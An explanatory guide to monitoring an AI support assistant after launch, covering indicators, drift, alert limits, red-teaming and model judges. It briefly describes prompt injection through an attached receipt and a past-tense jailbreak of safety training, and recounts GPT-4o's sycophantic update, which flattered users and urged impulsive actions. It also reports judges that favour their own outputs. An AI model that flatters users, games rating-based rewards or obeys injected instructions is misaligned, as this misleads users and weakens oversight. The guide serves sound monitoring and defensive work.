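# Monitoring AI features after launch: performance indicators, periodic red-teaming and retraining triggers

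## What steady-state monitoring is and why a launched feature needs it

Steady-state monitoring is the routine care of an AI feature after its launch. An AI feature is a product function that depends on a model, together with the prompts, data sources, tools and filters around that model. Examples include a bank's automatic fraud check and a chatbot that answers customers' questions on a shop's website. Steady state begins once the team has dealt with the problems of the first weeks and lasts until the feature is withdrawn.

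The team that runs the feature has three duties in this period. It tracks key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure over time whether the feature does its job within acceptable harm and cost. It periodically red-teams the feature, which means that people or programs deliberately try to make it fail or cause harm so that the team can fix weaknesses before outsiders exploit them. It also decides when to retrain or replace the model, preferably using a retraining trigger, a condition written down in advance that prompts the team to make this decision.

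Each duty supplies material for the next. When an indicator worsens, the red team has a place to look. Red-teaming finds failures that ordinary customers rarely provoke, and each successful attack becomes a test to repeat and often something new to count in live traffic. Failed conversations and successful attacks then serve as examples for retraining or as tests that a replacement model must pass. The work starts again with the new model, because it makes the old red-team results out of date, and often the baseline too (the value of an indicator in an accepted reference period, against which the team compares later values).

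### The support assistant

As an example, an invented retailer has a support assistant on its website that handles 20,000 conversations a week. All figures are illustrative. The assistant contains two models. A language model rented from a vendor answers from the retailer's help articles and can issue small refunds. A classifier built by the retailer scores every conversation for refund fraud. At baseline, 92% of the assistant's answers are correct. If each conversation contains one answer that matters, 1,600 customers a week get a wrong one, and each percentage-point drop in accuracy adds 200 more.

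The retailer has much more control over the classifier than over the rented model. It holds the classifier's weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) and training data, so it can retrain the classifier whenever it likes. With the rented model, its usual options are to rewrite the prompt, switch versions or change vendors, and the vendor can alter the model without asking the retailer.

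### What changes after launch

Unless the retailer retrains it, the classifier keeps exactly the weights it had on launch day. Nearly everything around those weights moves. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, and they point out that the learned component is commonly a small part of a working system, while much of the operational risk lies in data dependencies, configuration, connecting code and the software that uses the outputs. For the assistant, the things that can change are:

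- users and their questions
- the right answers
- the vendor's model
- prompts and settings
- connected data and tools
- the serving infrastructure
- attackers

Changes in the first two are called drift. If x is what a customer asks and y is the right answer, data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs the model receives. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the right answer to a given input.

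Data drift affects the assistant when, for example, the retailer starts selling furniture and customers begin to ask about delivery to the fourth floor. Suppose such questions grow to 15% of traffic and the assistant answers 70% of them correctly, compared with 92% of other questions. The overall share of correct answers falls from 92% to 88.7% (0.85 × 92% + 0.15 × 70%). The assistant then gives about 660 more wrong answers a week, although it has become no worse at any question it handled before.

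In concept drift, the right answer changes even though the inputs look the same. Suppose the retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30. A customer asks whether shoes bought six weeks ago can be returned, in the same words customers used last month, but the right answer is now no. If nobody updates the help article, the assistant will keep approving these returns, and a check on inputs alone would show nothing unusual.

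The vendor's model is a harder case because the retailer may not know when it has changed. Developers who use an ordinary software library can test a new version before adopting it, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that a hosted language model's behaviour can change with no new version number or address. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine vendors disclose. Part of the problem is aliases, which are stable names that a vendor points at whichever version it currently favours. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions. All nine vendors also offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently stands for.

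Asking for a dated version therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same. A vendor can revise a safety filter or the rules that route requests without changing the model's weights or name. Abraham and Bucknall found no vendor that lets outsiders verify that the model being served is the one the vendor evaluated. They worked from public documents and standard access, so their results show how little a customer can find out but don't measure how often vendors change their systems.

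There is some direct evidence of how often vendors' models change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints (the addresses at which customers' software reaches a model) every hour for more than four months and detected 37 changes, mostly on models whose weights are public. At least 152 of the endpoints therefore had no detected change. The method also picks up very small differences, many of which a shop's customers would never notice. A retailer should expect the vendor's model to change occasionally, but should not assume that such a change caused every bad week.

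Changing a prompt or setting can harm a feature as much as changing the model. In spring 2026, users complained that the coding tool from the AI company Anthropic had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug and a new instruction to be brief. The retailer's own staff make this kind of change whenever they edit the assistant's instructions.

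The data and tools the assistant connects to can also change. Another department might rewrite a help article and drop the one sentence that mattered. The payments team might switch the refund tool from euros to cents. The "account age" field, which the fraud classifier relies on, might start arriving in months instead of days, making every long-standing customer look new. Naveed and colleagues warn that such errors can pass unnoticed into otherwise healthy models.

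The serving infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that run the model, belongs to the vendor in one case and to the retailer in the other. It can also make answers worse without an outage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers faults from August and September 2025, reports that a routing error sent 16% of one model's requests to the wrong servers during the worst hour.

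Attackers are the only source of change that works against the retailer on purpose. One customer finds a story that reliably gets a refund and posts it on a forum. Another tries prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that the model reads, such as an attached receipt, to divert it from its task. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how to find a prompt that works, so a guardrail may still be good enough for a shop if breaking it takes more effort than the refunds are worth. But that balance shifts as attackers learn, so Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates to the guardrails and preparation for quick recovery.

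### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

A careful team will have tested the assistant before launch, perhaps on several hundred questions with known answers. These tests catch gross faults with little effort and give the team a baseline for later results. They still leave much unknown about how the assistant will perform after launch, partly because the team runs them under controlled conditions. Test questions tend to be complete, polite and asked one at a time, while real customers paste in half an order number, change the subject and come back an hour later.

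The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between results in such tests and behaviour in real use. In one of its examples, language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks (standard test sets) as more reliable models.

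A separate problem is that the same question can produce different answers, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word fragment and normally draws one at random. Chauvin and colleagues describe a second cause that remains even without the random draw. The probabilities themselves fluctuate slightly, depending on which machine does the work and which other requests it is processing at the same time.

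Small tests can easily miss a fault that appears only occasionally. Suppose the assistant answers a certain question correctly 95% of the time. One trial has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and ten independent trials still have about a 60% chance of missing it (0.95 to the tenth power). If 400 customers a week ask that question, about 20 of them get a wrong answer every week.

The last difficulty is that people use features in ways nobody foresaw. According to the same safety report, researchers have bypassed models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which probably nobody would have thought to put on a checklist beforehand. Better tests would narrow the gap somewhat. The retailer can replay last month's real conversations instead of inventing them, but it cannot replay questions about furniture it does not yet sell, or grade answers against a return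 policy that nobody has written.

### What older practice supplies

Monitoring software in operation long predates the current generation of AI. By 2008 software teams were converging on DevOps, a practice that joins development to daily operation and relies heavily on automated tests. AI teams inherit from it the habit of watching response time, availability, throughput and error rates around the clock. The assistant needs those measures, but they are badly incomplete. It can reply within two seconds, in good English and without an error message, and still be wrong about the return period. Naveed and colleagues call such cases silent failures.

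MLOps, the corresponding practice for machine learning, added checks on incoming data, comparison of live inputs with training data, a register of model versions, and routine retraining. The practice for language models is now called LLMOps. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, presents it as a combination of DevOps, MLOps and data engineering, in which detecting drift leads either to retraining or to a message to an engineer. Both responses suit the retailer's classifier, but only the message is of much use for the rented model.

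### NIST's definition and its six categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to map post-deployment monitoring as a whole. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'", which includes tracking, evaluation and data gathering. It covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out economic trends and other effects on society at large. It divides monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question.

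| Category | NIST's question | What the retailer might watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of correct answers |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response time, failures of the refund tool |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand the answers and know that a machine wrote them |
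| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Prompt injections that succeed |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Consumer and privacy rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers lose rightful refunds more often |

The definition covers only measurement, not what a team should do about a bad result. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that the plan for responding to an anomaly is often unclear. Guidance on retraining, repair and rollback (returning to an earlier version of a model, prompt or setting) has to come from elsewhere.

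The six categories are based on what practitioners and researchers discuss. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a first set from 23 papers, partly by having three language models sort the abstracts. It then held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium at the third. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme and revised the categories, while the literature review grew to 87 papers. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, while security made up a larger share of the papers. Using both sources makes the categories a sensible checklist for avoiding gaps in monitoring, but they are not ranked, and NIST did not test whether monitoring based on them catches more failures.

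Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Participants lacked standards and reliable ground truth (the correct answers or real outcomes used to score a model), and they could not agree on how often to monitor. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection as work to be done. SI stands for super intelligence, the term the US government now uses.

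In the review by Naveed and colleagues, from the same month, 45 of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool include no formal evaluation, 24 include only offline or controlled evaluations, and nine include evaluations in live production. A retailer that buys a monitoring product should therefore test it on known faults, such as last year's outdated return policy, before trusting it to find new ones.

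## Choosing the indicators and setting their alert limits

The retailer could track hundreds of numbers about its assistant, but most of them would never change a decision. In NIST's workshops, Rao and colleagues heard that it is often unclear what exactly to monitor. Participants also named as a major obstacle the streetlight effect, in which people search where data are easy to get rather than where the trouble is likely to be. Dashboards fill up with response times and conversation counts because the logs record them automatically, while finding out whether a customer got the refund she was owed takes work.

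### From purpose and harms to a short list

A team can avoid this by starting from the feature's purpose, stated as a claim that could turn out to be false. For the assistant, the claim might be that customers with a routine problem get the right answer, or the refund they are owed, without waiting for staff and at a lower cost than a phone call. The team then lists who could get hurt when the feature fails. A customer might lose a refund she is owed or have her address shown to a stranger, the retailer might pay out to fraudsters, and staff might spend their days fixing problems caused by bad answers.

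Each part of the feature's purpose and each harm needs at least one indicator. An indicator is worth tracking only if the team can name what it would do differently at a bad value. For hospital laboratories, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a similar list, chosen in advance, that covers clinically important errors, outcomes for subgroups, latency and availability.

The assistant's list has eleven indicators. An indicator's delay is the time between a conversation and a usable value. Its owner is the person who must respond when the value reaches the alert limit.

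| Group | Indicator and definition | Data source | Delay | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Resolution: share of conversations with no further contact about the same problem within 7 days | Contact records | 7 days | Head of customer service |
| Outcome | Fraud losses: value of refunds later confirmed as fraudulent, per 1,000 conversations | Payment disputes, investigations | Up to 90 days | Fraud manager |
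| Answer quality | Correct answers: share of graded conversations whose main answer matches current policy | Random sample of 400 a week | Up to 7 days | Support quality lead |
| Safety | Refunds outside policy: share of the assistant's refunds that break the retailer's rules | Refund log compared with orders | 1 day | Payments manager |
| Safety | Privacy leaks: confirmed cases of one customer seeing another's data | Automatic scan, complaints | Hours to days | Security lead |
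| Service | Response time: the time within which 95% of replies arrive | Server logs | Minutes | Engineer on call |
| Service | Errors: share of model requests and refund calls that fail | Server logs | Minutes | Engineer on call |
| Service | Cost: vendor fees and staff time per resolved conversation | Invoices, time records | 7 days | Product manager |
| Human use | Overrides: share of fraud flags that staff reverse | Case records | 2 to 3 days | Fraud manager |
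| Human use | Escalations: share of conversations that pass to a human agent | Conversation logs | 1 day | Head of customer service |
| Human use | Complaints: number per 1,000 conversations | Complaints inbox | Days to weeks | Head of customer service |

The indicators closest to what the retailer cares about tend to take the longest to show a problem. If the fraud classifier breaks in January, the full losses may not appear until April, when the last customers' banks have finished disputing payments. Staff overrides are a cruder signal, but they appear within days. For a similar reason, the radiology group in *State of the AI* uses both automated daily checks, which send technical failures straight to IT staff, and a weekly review of utilization, failures and data drift, which picks up trends that are hard to see from day to day.

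A participant in a NIST workshop warned that customers ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Complaint counts and survey scores are therefore poor measures of the typical customer's experience, but a sudden rise in complaints or negative responses is still worth investigating.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 5% of the assistant's conversations are in Spanish, and a botched prompt edit cuts the share of correct answers in them from 92% to 60%. If the other conversations stay at 92%, the overall share drops only to 90.4% (0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 60%). If they happen to improve to 93.7%, the overall share stays at 92%. In either case, if 1,000 Spanish-speaking customers use the assistant that week, 400 of them get a wrong answer, up from 80 before the edit.

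The same thing happens on a much larger scale at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI staff found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a sample of conversations, which came to about 560,000 people. Such a small share of users would not show up in an average satisfaction score.

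The retailer should therefore split its main indicators by the groups whose problems are most likely to go unnoticed, such as customers writing in a minority language, first-time buyers, and buyers of newly added products. It should choose these groups in advance, because anyone who searches enough groups afterwards will find one that had a bad week by chance.

### Counter-indicators

Some indicators are also targets that the team is trying to raise or lower, and the easiest way to do so may make the feature worse. For example, a team under pressure to reduce escalations can hide the button that calls a human agent. A counter-indicator is a second number that would get worse if the team took such a shortcut.

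| Target | How it could improve while the assistant gets worse | Counter-indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer escalations | Customers cannot find a human agent | Resolution, complaints |
| Lower fraud losses | The classifier flags honest customers | Overrides |
| Lower cost | A cheaper model gives poorer answers | Correct answers |
| Higher customer ratings | The assistant grants refunds it should refuse | Refunds outside policy |

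Spotify has a formal version of this for its A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a changed product and the rest keep the old one. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) distinguishes success metrics, which a change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not fall by more than a set margin. In the paper's example, the change should increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are the guardrail because users might only be swapping podcasts for music.

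Spotify also tracks whether the test is sound, for instance whether users were split between the two versions in the intended ratio. The retailer needs a similar check. If its graders skip the long, confusing conversations, the share of correct answers will rise even though the assistant hasn't changed. The retailer could detect this by counting how many of the sampled conversations receive a grade.

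### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The last pair in the table matters if the retailer adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because customers like being told yes and may rate answers accordingly. OpenAI had the same problem in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

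OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

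Before launch, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked fine, including those that tested behaviour. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, report that it stood out among several candidates. Four employees told them that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

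OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, a step it calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss that problem. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against favourable numbers, and it launched the model. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

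OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday the problems with the model's behavior were clear, and late that night staff edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. They began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback didn't entirely solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because it didn't want to lose the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. Neither an earlier version nor a baseline is necessarily acceptable.

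OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. It would give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions.

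### Goodhart's law

What happened is usually called Goodhart's law, from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies it with a simple model, M = G + ξ, where G is the goal, M is the measure, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. In ChatGPT's case, G would be how much an answer helps the user and M how much the user likes it, so flattery adds to ξ.

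The version with the highest M has a high G, a high ξ or some of each. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, half of any lead in M is real on average, so a version that scores four points above average on the measure is expected to be about two points above average on the goal. If ξ has a thick tail, so that enormous discrepancies occasionally occur, M and G can be negatively correlated among the very highest scores, and a higher score then tends to indicate a worse version.

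OpenAI trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers, then chose among the resulting candidates partly by the same measure. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the training, because it had the same blind spot. A counter-indicator has to be based on something other than whether users like the answers.

Experiments confirm that user ratings would not help here. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 2,405 people consider conflicts with others. Most considered written scenarios, while 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In two of the experiments, also covered in an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee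 and colleagues, 2025), they rated the quality of the replies about 9% higher. The participants were all in the US and the subject was personal conflict, so the size of the effect may differ for customers returning a product.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that includes other ways for a measure to fail. Its first type, regressional, is the one in the simple model, where the measure is an imperfect stand-in for the goal. In the extremal type, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. A modest fall in escalations may reflect better answers, but a fall to almost zero probably means that customers can't reach anyone. In the causal type, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Satisfied customers may have short conversations, for example, but shortening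 conversations won't make customers satisfied. In the fourth type, adversarial, someone games the measure, as fraudsters do when they learn which stories get a low score from the classifier.

The extremal type is especially hard to catch through monitoring. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the measure may show no sign of breaking down while there is little pressure on it. Several good quarters with a target are therefore weak evidence that the team can safely push harder on it.

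OpenAI's later work on sycophancy shows one way to deal with this. In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. In offline tests, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. This drop would prove little by itself, because the company had trained the model to lower such a score. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports preliminary figures from a random sample of live responses, where sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

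### Baselines and sampling error

The retailer needs a baseline to judge whether 90% correct is bad news. It should measure this over several ordinary weeks, after the launch problems have settled and outside the Christmas rush, and check that performance in those weeks was good enough to maintain. Grading 400 conversations a week for eight weeks, for example, would estimate the 92% baseline to within about one percentage point.

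The team should then keep the same baseline until it has a reason to change it, such as a new model or a new returns policy. If it instead compares each month with the month before, a slow decline will never trigger an alert. An assistant that loses half a percentage point a month falls from 92% to 86% in a year.

Because the retailer grades only a sample, the weekly figure will bounce around even if the assistant doesn't change. One of NIST's workshop participants called recording this uncertainty "extremely important" and said that in practice people ignore it. For a share p measured on n randomly chosen conversations, the typical size of the bounce is the standard error:

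standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.92 × 0.08/400) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true value and 99.7% within three. Factories have long set the alert limits on charts of defect rates, called p-charts, at three standard errors. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the formula for these limits as p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n). For the assistant, the lower limit is just under 88%, and an unchanged assistant will fall below it by chance roughly once a decade.

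Because the limit is set to produce so few false alarms, the chart also misses many real declines. If the true share of correct answers drops to 90%, the assistant will give 400 more wrong answers every week. The weekly sample results will centre on 90% with a standard error of 1.5 points, and will fall below the limit in only about 8% of weeks. On average, the retailer would wait about 12 weeks for an alert, and the assistant would give about 5,000 more wrong answers in that time.

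How many conversations would the retailer have to grade to see this fall reliably in one sample? Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 90%. The normal distribution supplies the multipliers 1.645 and 0.84 for these two probabilities, and the required number is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,220

That is three times the weekly sample. The formula squares the size of the fall, here 0.02, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations.

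The retailer doesn't have to grade 1,220 conversations every week, though. It can set a warning limit at two standard errors, or about 89.3%. If the true rate falls to 90%, the weekly result will drop below that limit in about a third of weeks. The limit will also produce one or two false warnings a year. After a warning, the graders can draw 1,220 fresh conversations from the same week, since the other 19,600 are still in the logs. This is better than adding to the original 400, which were singled out because they looked bad. Methods that accumulate evidence from week to week can also find small declines with less grading.

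The Spanish-speaking customers show why separate limits for subgroups are useful. When their answers are at 60%, the overall share is still 90.4%, and the overall chart triggers an alert in only about 4% of weeks. A random sample of 400 conversations will include about 20 in Spanish. The three-standard-error limit for a sample of 20 is very loose, at about 74%, but a drop to 60% would still trigger an alert in almost nine weeks out of ten. A drop to 85% would usually go unnoticed, so the retailer may want to grade extra Spanish conversations.

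These calculations assume that errors occur independently, but one outdated help article can cause errors in dozens of conversations in the same week. If the baseline weeks vary by clearly more than 1.4 points, the team should set its limits from the variation it has observed.

### Limits set by tolerable harm

A statistical limit identifies values that would be surprising if nothing had changed, but it doesn't reflect how much damage the retailer can accept. A harm limit is based on that amount. Suppose the head of customer service decides that the retailer will tolerate at most 2,000 wrong answers a week. That is 10% of 20,000 conversations, so the harm limit is 90% correct, however many conversations the team grades.

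The two limits can conflict badly. With 400 graded conversations a week, the three-standard-error limit is near 88%, which lets the assistant stay at the edge of tolerable harm for months without triggering an alarm. This limit also rewards the team for grading fewer conversations. If the team cuts its grading to 100 a week, the limit drops to about 84%, and there will be fewer alarms because the estimate is less precise. Even if the assistant's wrong answers then doubled, the chart would show no alarm in more than half of all weeks.

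*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes a rule for product launches that works the other way. A central board fixes in advance how much expected loss the organisation will accept, and the rule is more likely to block a launch when the evidence is noisier. Spotify's guardrails also put the burden of proof on the change, because the experiment must show that any decline is smaller than the margin. That standard would be demanding for the retailer, because if it grades 400 conversations and 92% are correct, it still can't quite rule out, at the 5% level, that the true share is below 90%.

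The retailer should use a harm limit wherever it can say how much harm a given value of an indicator represents, and above all where a single event is serious. One confirmed privacy leak is enough to justify action without a significance test. Even if graders find no leaks in a sample of 400 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 150 conversations a week, so the retailer needs to scan every conversation automatically for leaks.

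Alert limits should also be based on harm when there is so much data that even trivial changes are statistically significant. The retailer measures response time on every conversation, so it could detect a slowdown that no customer would notice. In a related case, OpenAI's gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on a test for sexually exploitative content, and the difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs to decide how much the decline mattered, and judged that the policy violations were of low severity.

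Statistical limits are most useful while an indicator is still well within the tolerable range, or when nobody knows at what value harm begins. If the share of conversations passed to a human agent jumps from its usual 12% to 15%, measured on all 20,000 conversations, the change is far too large to be sampling error. Something must have caused it, even if no customer has suffered.

Many indicators should therefore have both kinds of limit, with different consequences. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, which may lead to anything from an investigation to temporary suspension when safety is at risk. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for improving recommendations. The system blocks a change only for severe deterioration, sends moderate cases to human reviewers, and only records some other metrics. For the assistant, a week at 89% correct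 would prompt the graders to recheck the logs, while a burst of refunds outside policy would shut off the refund tool until someone had found the cause. The retailer should write these limits down before the first bad week, while nobody yet has a launch or bonus at stake that might lead them to argue for looser limits.

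## Measuring answer quality on live traffic

The share of correct answers is the hardest of the assistant's indicators to measure, because someone has to compare each conversation with a right answer that the logs don't contain. That answer may come late, as when a bank confirms a fraud three months after the refund. Finding it usually costs money, because staff have to look up the policy and the order. Sometimes it never comes, as when a customer is wrongly told that her shoes are too old to return. She will probably keep them, and the retailer's records won't show the mistake.

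Hospitals have the same problem with models that predict illness. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that ground truth is often late, expensive or missing after deployment. One remedy is to use a surrogate label, such as readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome measured at 90 days. Surrogates are available sooner but are noisy, and their link with the real outcome can weaken over time.

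### Where the right answers come from

Payment disputes are the closest evidence to ground truth available for the fraud classifier, but they cover only refunds that the retailer paid. When staff refuse a flagged refund, no bank rules on whether the customer was honest, so disputes reveal the frauds the classifier missed but not the honest customers it blocked. To learn about those customers, the retailer could pay a small random share of flagged refunds under €20 and wait to see how many turn out to be fraudulent.

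Expert review of a random sample avoids this gap, because every conversation has the same chance of selection. But reviewing the 400 weekly conversations at five minutes each takes 33 hours, and staff spend most of that time reading conversations that went well.

Risk-weighted sampling makes better use of grading time. Suppose the retailer can identify 2,000 risky conversations a week in which 60% of answers are wrong, while 2.2% are wrong in the other 18,000, giving the usual 8% overall. If staff grade 100 risky conversations and 300 others, about 17% of the sample will be wrong. Weighting each group by its share of traffic corrects the estimate to the true figure (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2.2% ≈ 8%). The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a purely random sample of the same size, which would need almost 900 conversations to match it. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification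 Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) shows that a more general version of this design stays unbiased and can reduce the number of labels needed even when the guesses about risk are rough, although very bad guesses may limit the gain.

User ratings cost almost nothing to collect but may favour agreeable answers, as with ChatGPT. Behavioural signs also cover customers who never rate anything. A customer who writes again within a week, rephrases her question three times or asks for a human probably didn't get what she needed. These signs miss customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer, so the assistant tends to look better than it is. They also count some good answers as failures, for example when a customer writes again because the courier lost her parcel.

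The retailer can also keep a fixed test set of, say, 300 questions with agreed answers and run them every night through the same prompt, search, filters and vendor connection that customers use. Because the questions stay the same, a fall in the score suggests a change in the assistant rather than in its customers. But the set misses the same kinds of problems as tests before launch, and staff have to update its answer key whenever the policy changes. The score will also overstate the assistant's quality if staff keep adjusting the prompt until those 300 questions pass. Questions that trigger refunds need a dummy account so that the test doesn't pay out real money.

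### Model judges

A model judge can grade 20,000 conversations a week, which is too many for staff. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, priced a call to a strong judge at $0.00156, assuming about 600 tokens (word fragments) of input. At that price, grading every conversation would cost the retailer about $31 a week, or a few times that if conversations run long. It would still be difficult to know whether the grades are right.

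The judge needs a rubric, which is a written list of the criteria it applies. A request to rate each answer from 1 to 10 is a poor rubric, because staff would struggle to agree on the difference between a 6 and a 7. Yes-or-no questions are easier to check:

- Does the answer give the return period in the current policy?
- Does it tell the customer every step she needs to take?
- Does every refund it promises appear in the refund log?

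The judge must receive the current policy and the refund log along with the conversation. If it reads the same outdated help article as the assistant, it will approve the same mistakes.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) illustrates the weakness of numerical scores. Zhang and Yang had successive versions of several models grade machine-learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific justification for each one. When asked to list defects instead, it could still distinguish sound proposals from flawed ones. The same model graded code reviews without this problem, so teams have to test a judge on their own material.

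To test the judge, staff grade several hundred conversations without seeing its verdicts. They should use some of these to improve the rubric and keep the rest for measuring the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that systems built on model judges rarely make this separation. If two staff members often disagree on grades, the rubric is probably unclear.

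The percentage of verdicts on which the judge and staff agree can be very misleading. Suppose the retailer's judge passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It will agree with staff on 93.8% of conversations. But a useless judge that passed everything would agree on 92%, simply because 92% of the answers are correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

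Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each passed its usual share of answers at random. Kappa is 0.64 for the retailer's judge and 0 for the judge that passes everything.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where judges choose between two chatbot answers, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the agreement figure also leaves out pairs that people rated as ties. The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Public rankings are therefore a weak guide to how well a judge will grade refund conversations.

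It is more useful to measure how often the judge passes correct answers separately from how often it rejects wrong ones, because many judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and were tested on one hard task, but *SLMJury* (2026) found a milder form of the same tendency. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small judges.

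### Other biases and their size

Judges can also favor their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that yes-or-no criteria don't prevent this, even when a program can verify the right verdict. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion if they had written it. On a benchmark of medical conversations, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. The retailer should therefore choose a judge from a different model family than the assistant's.

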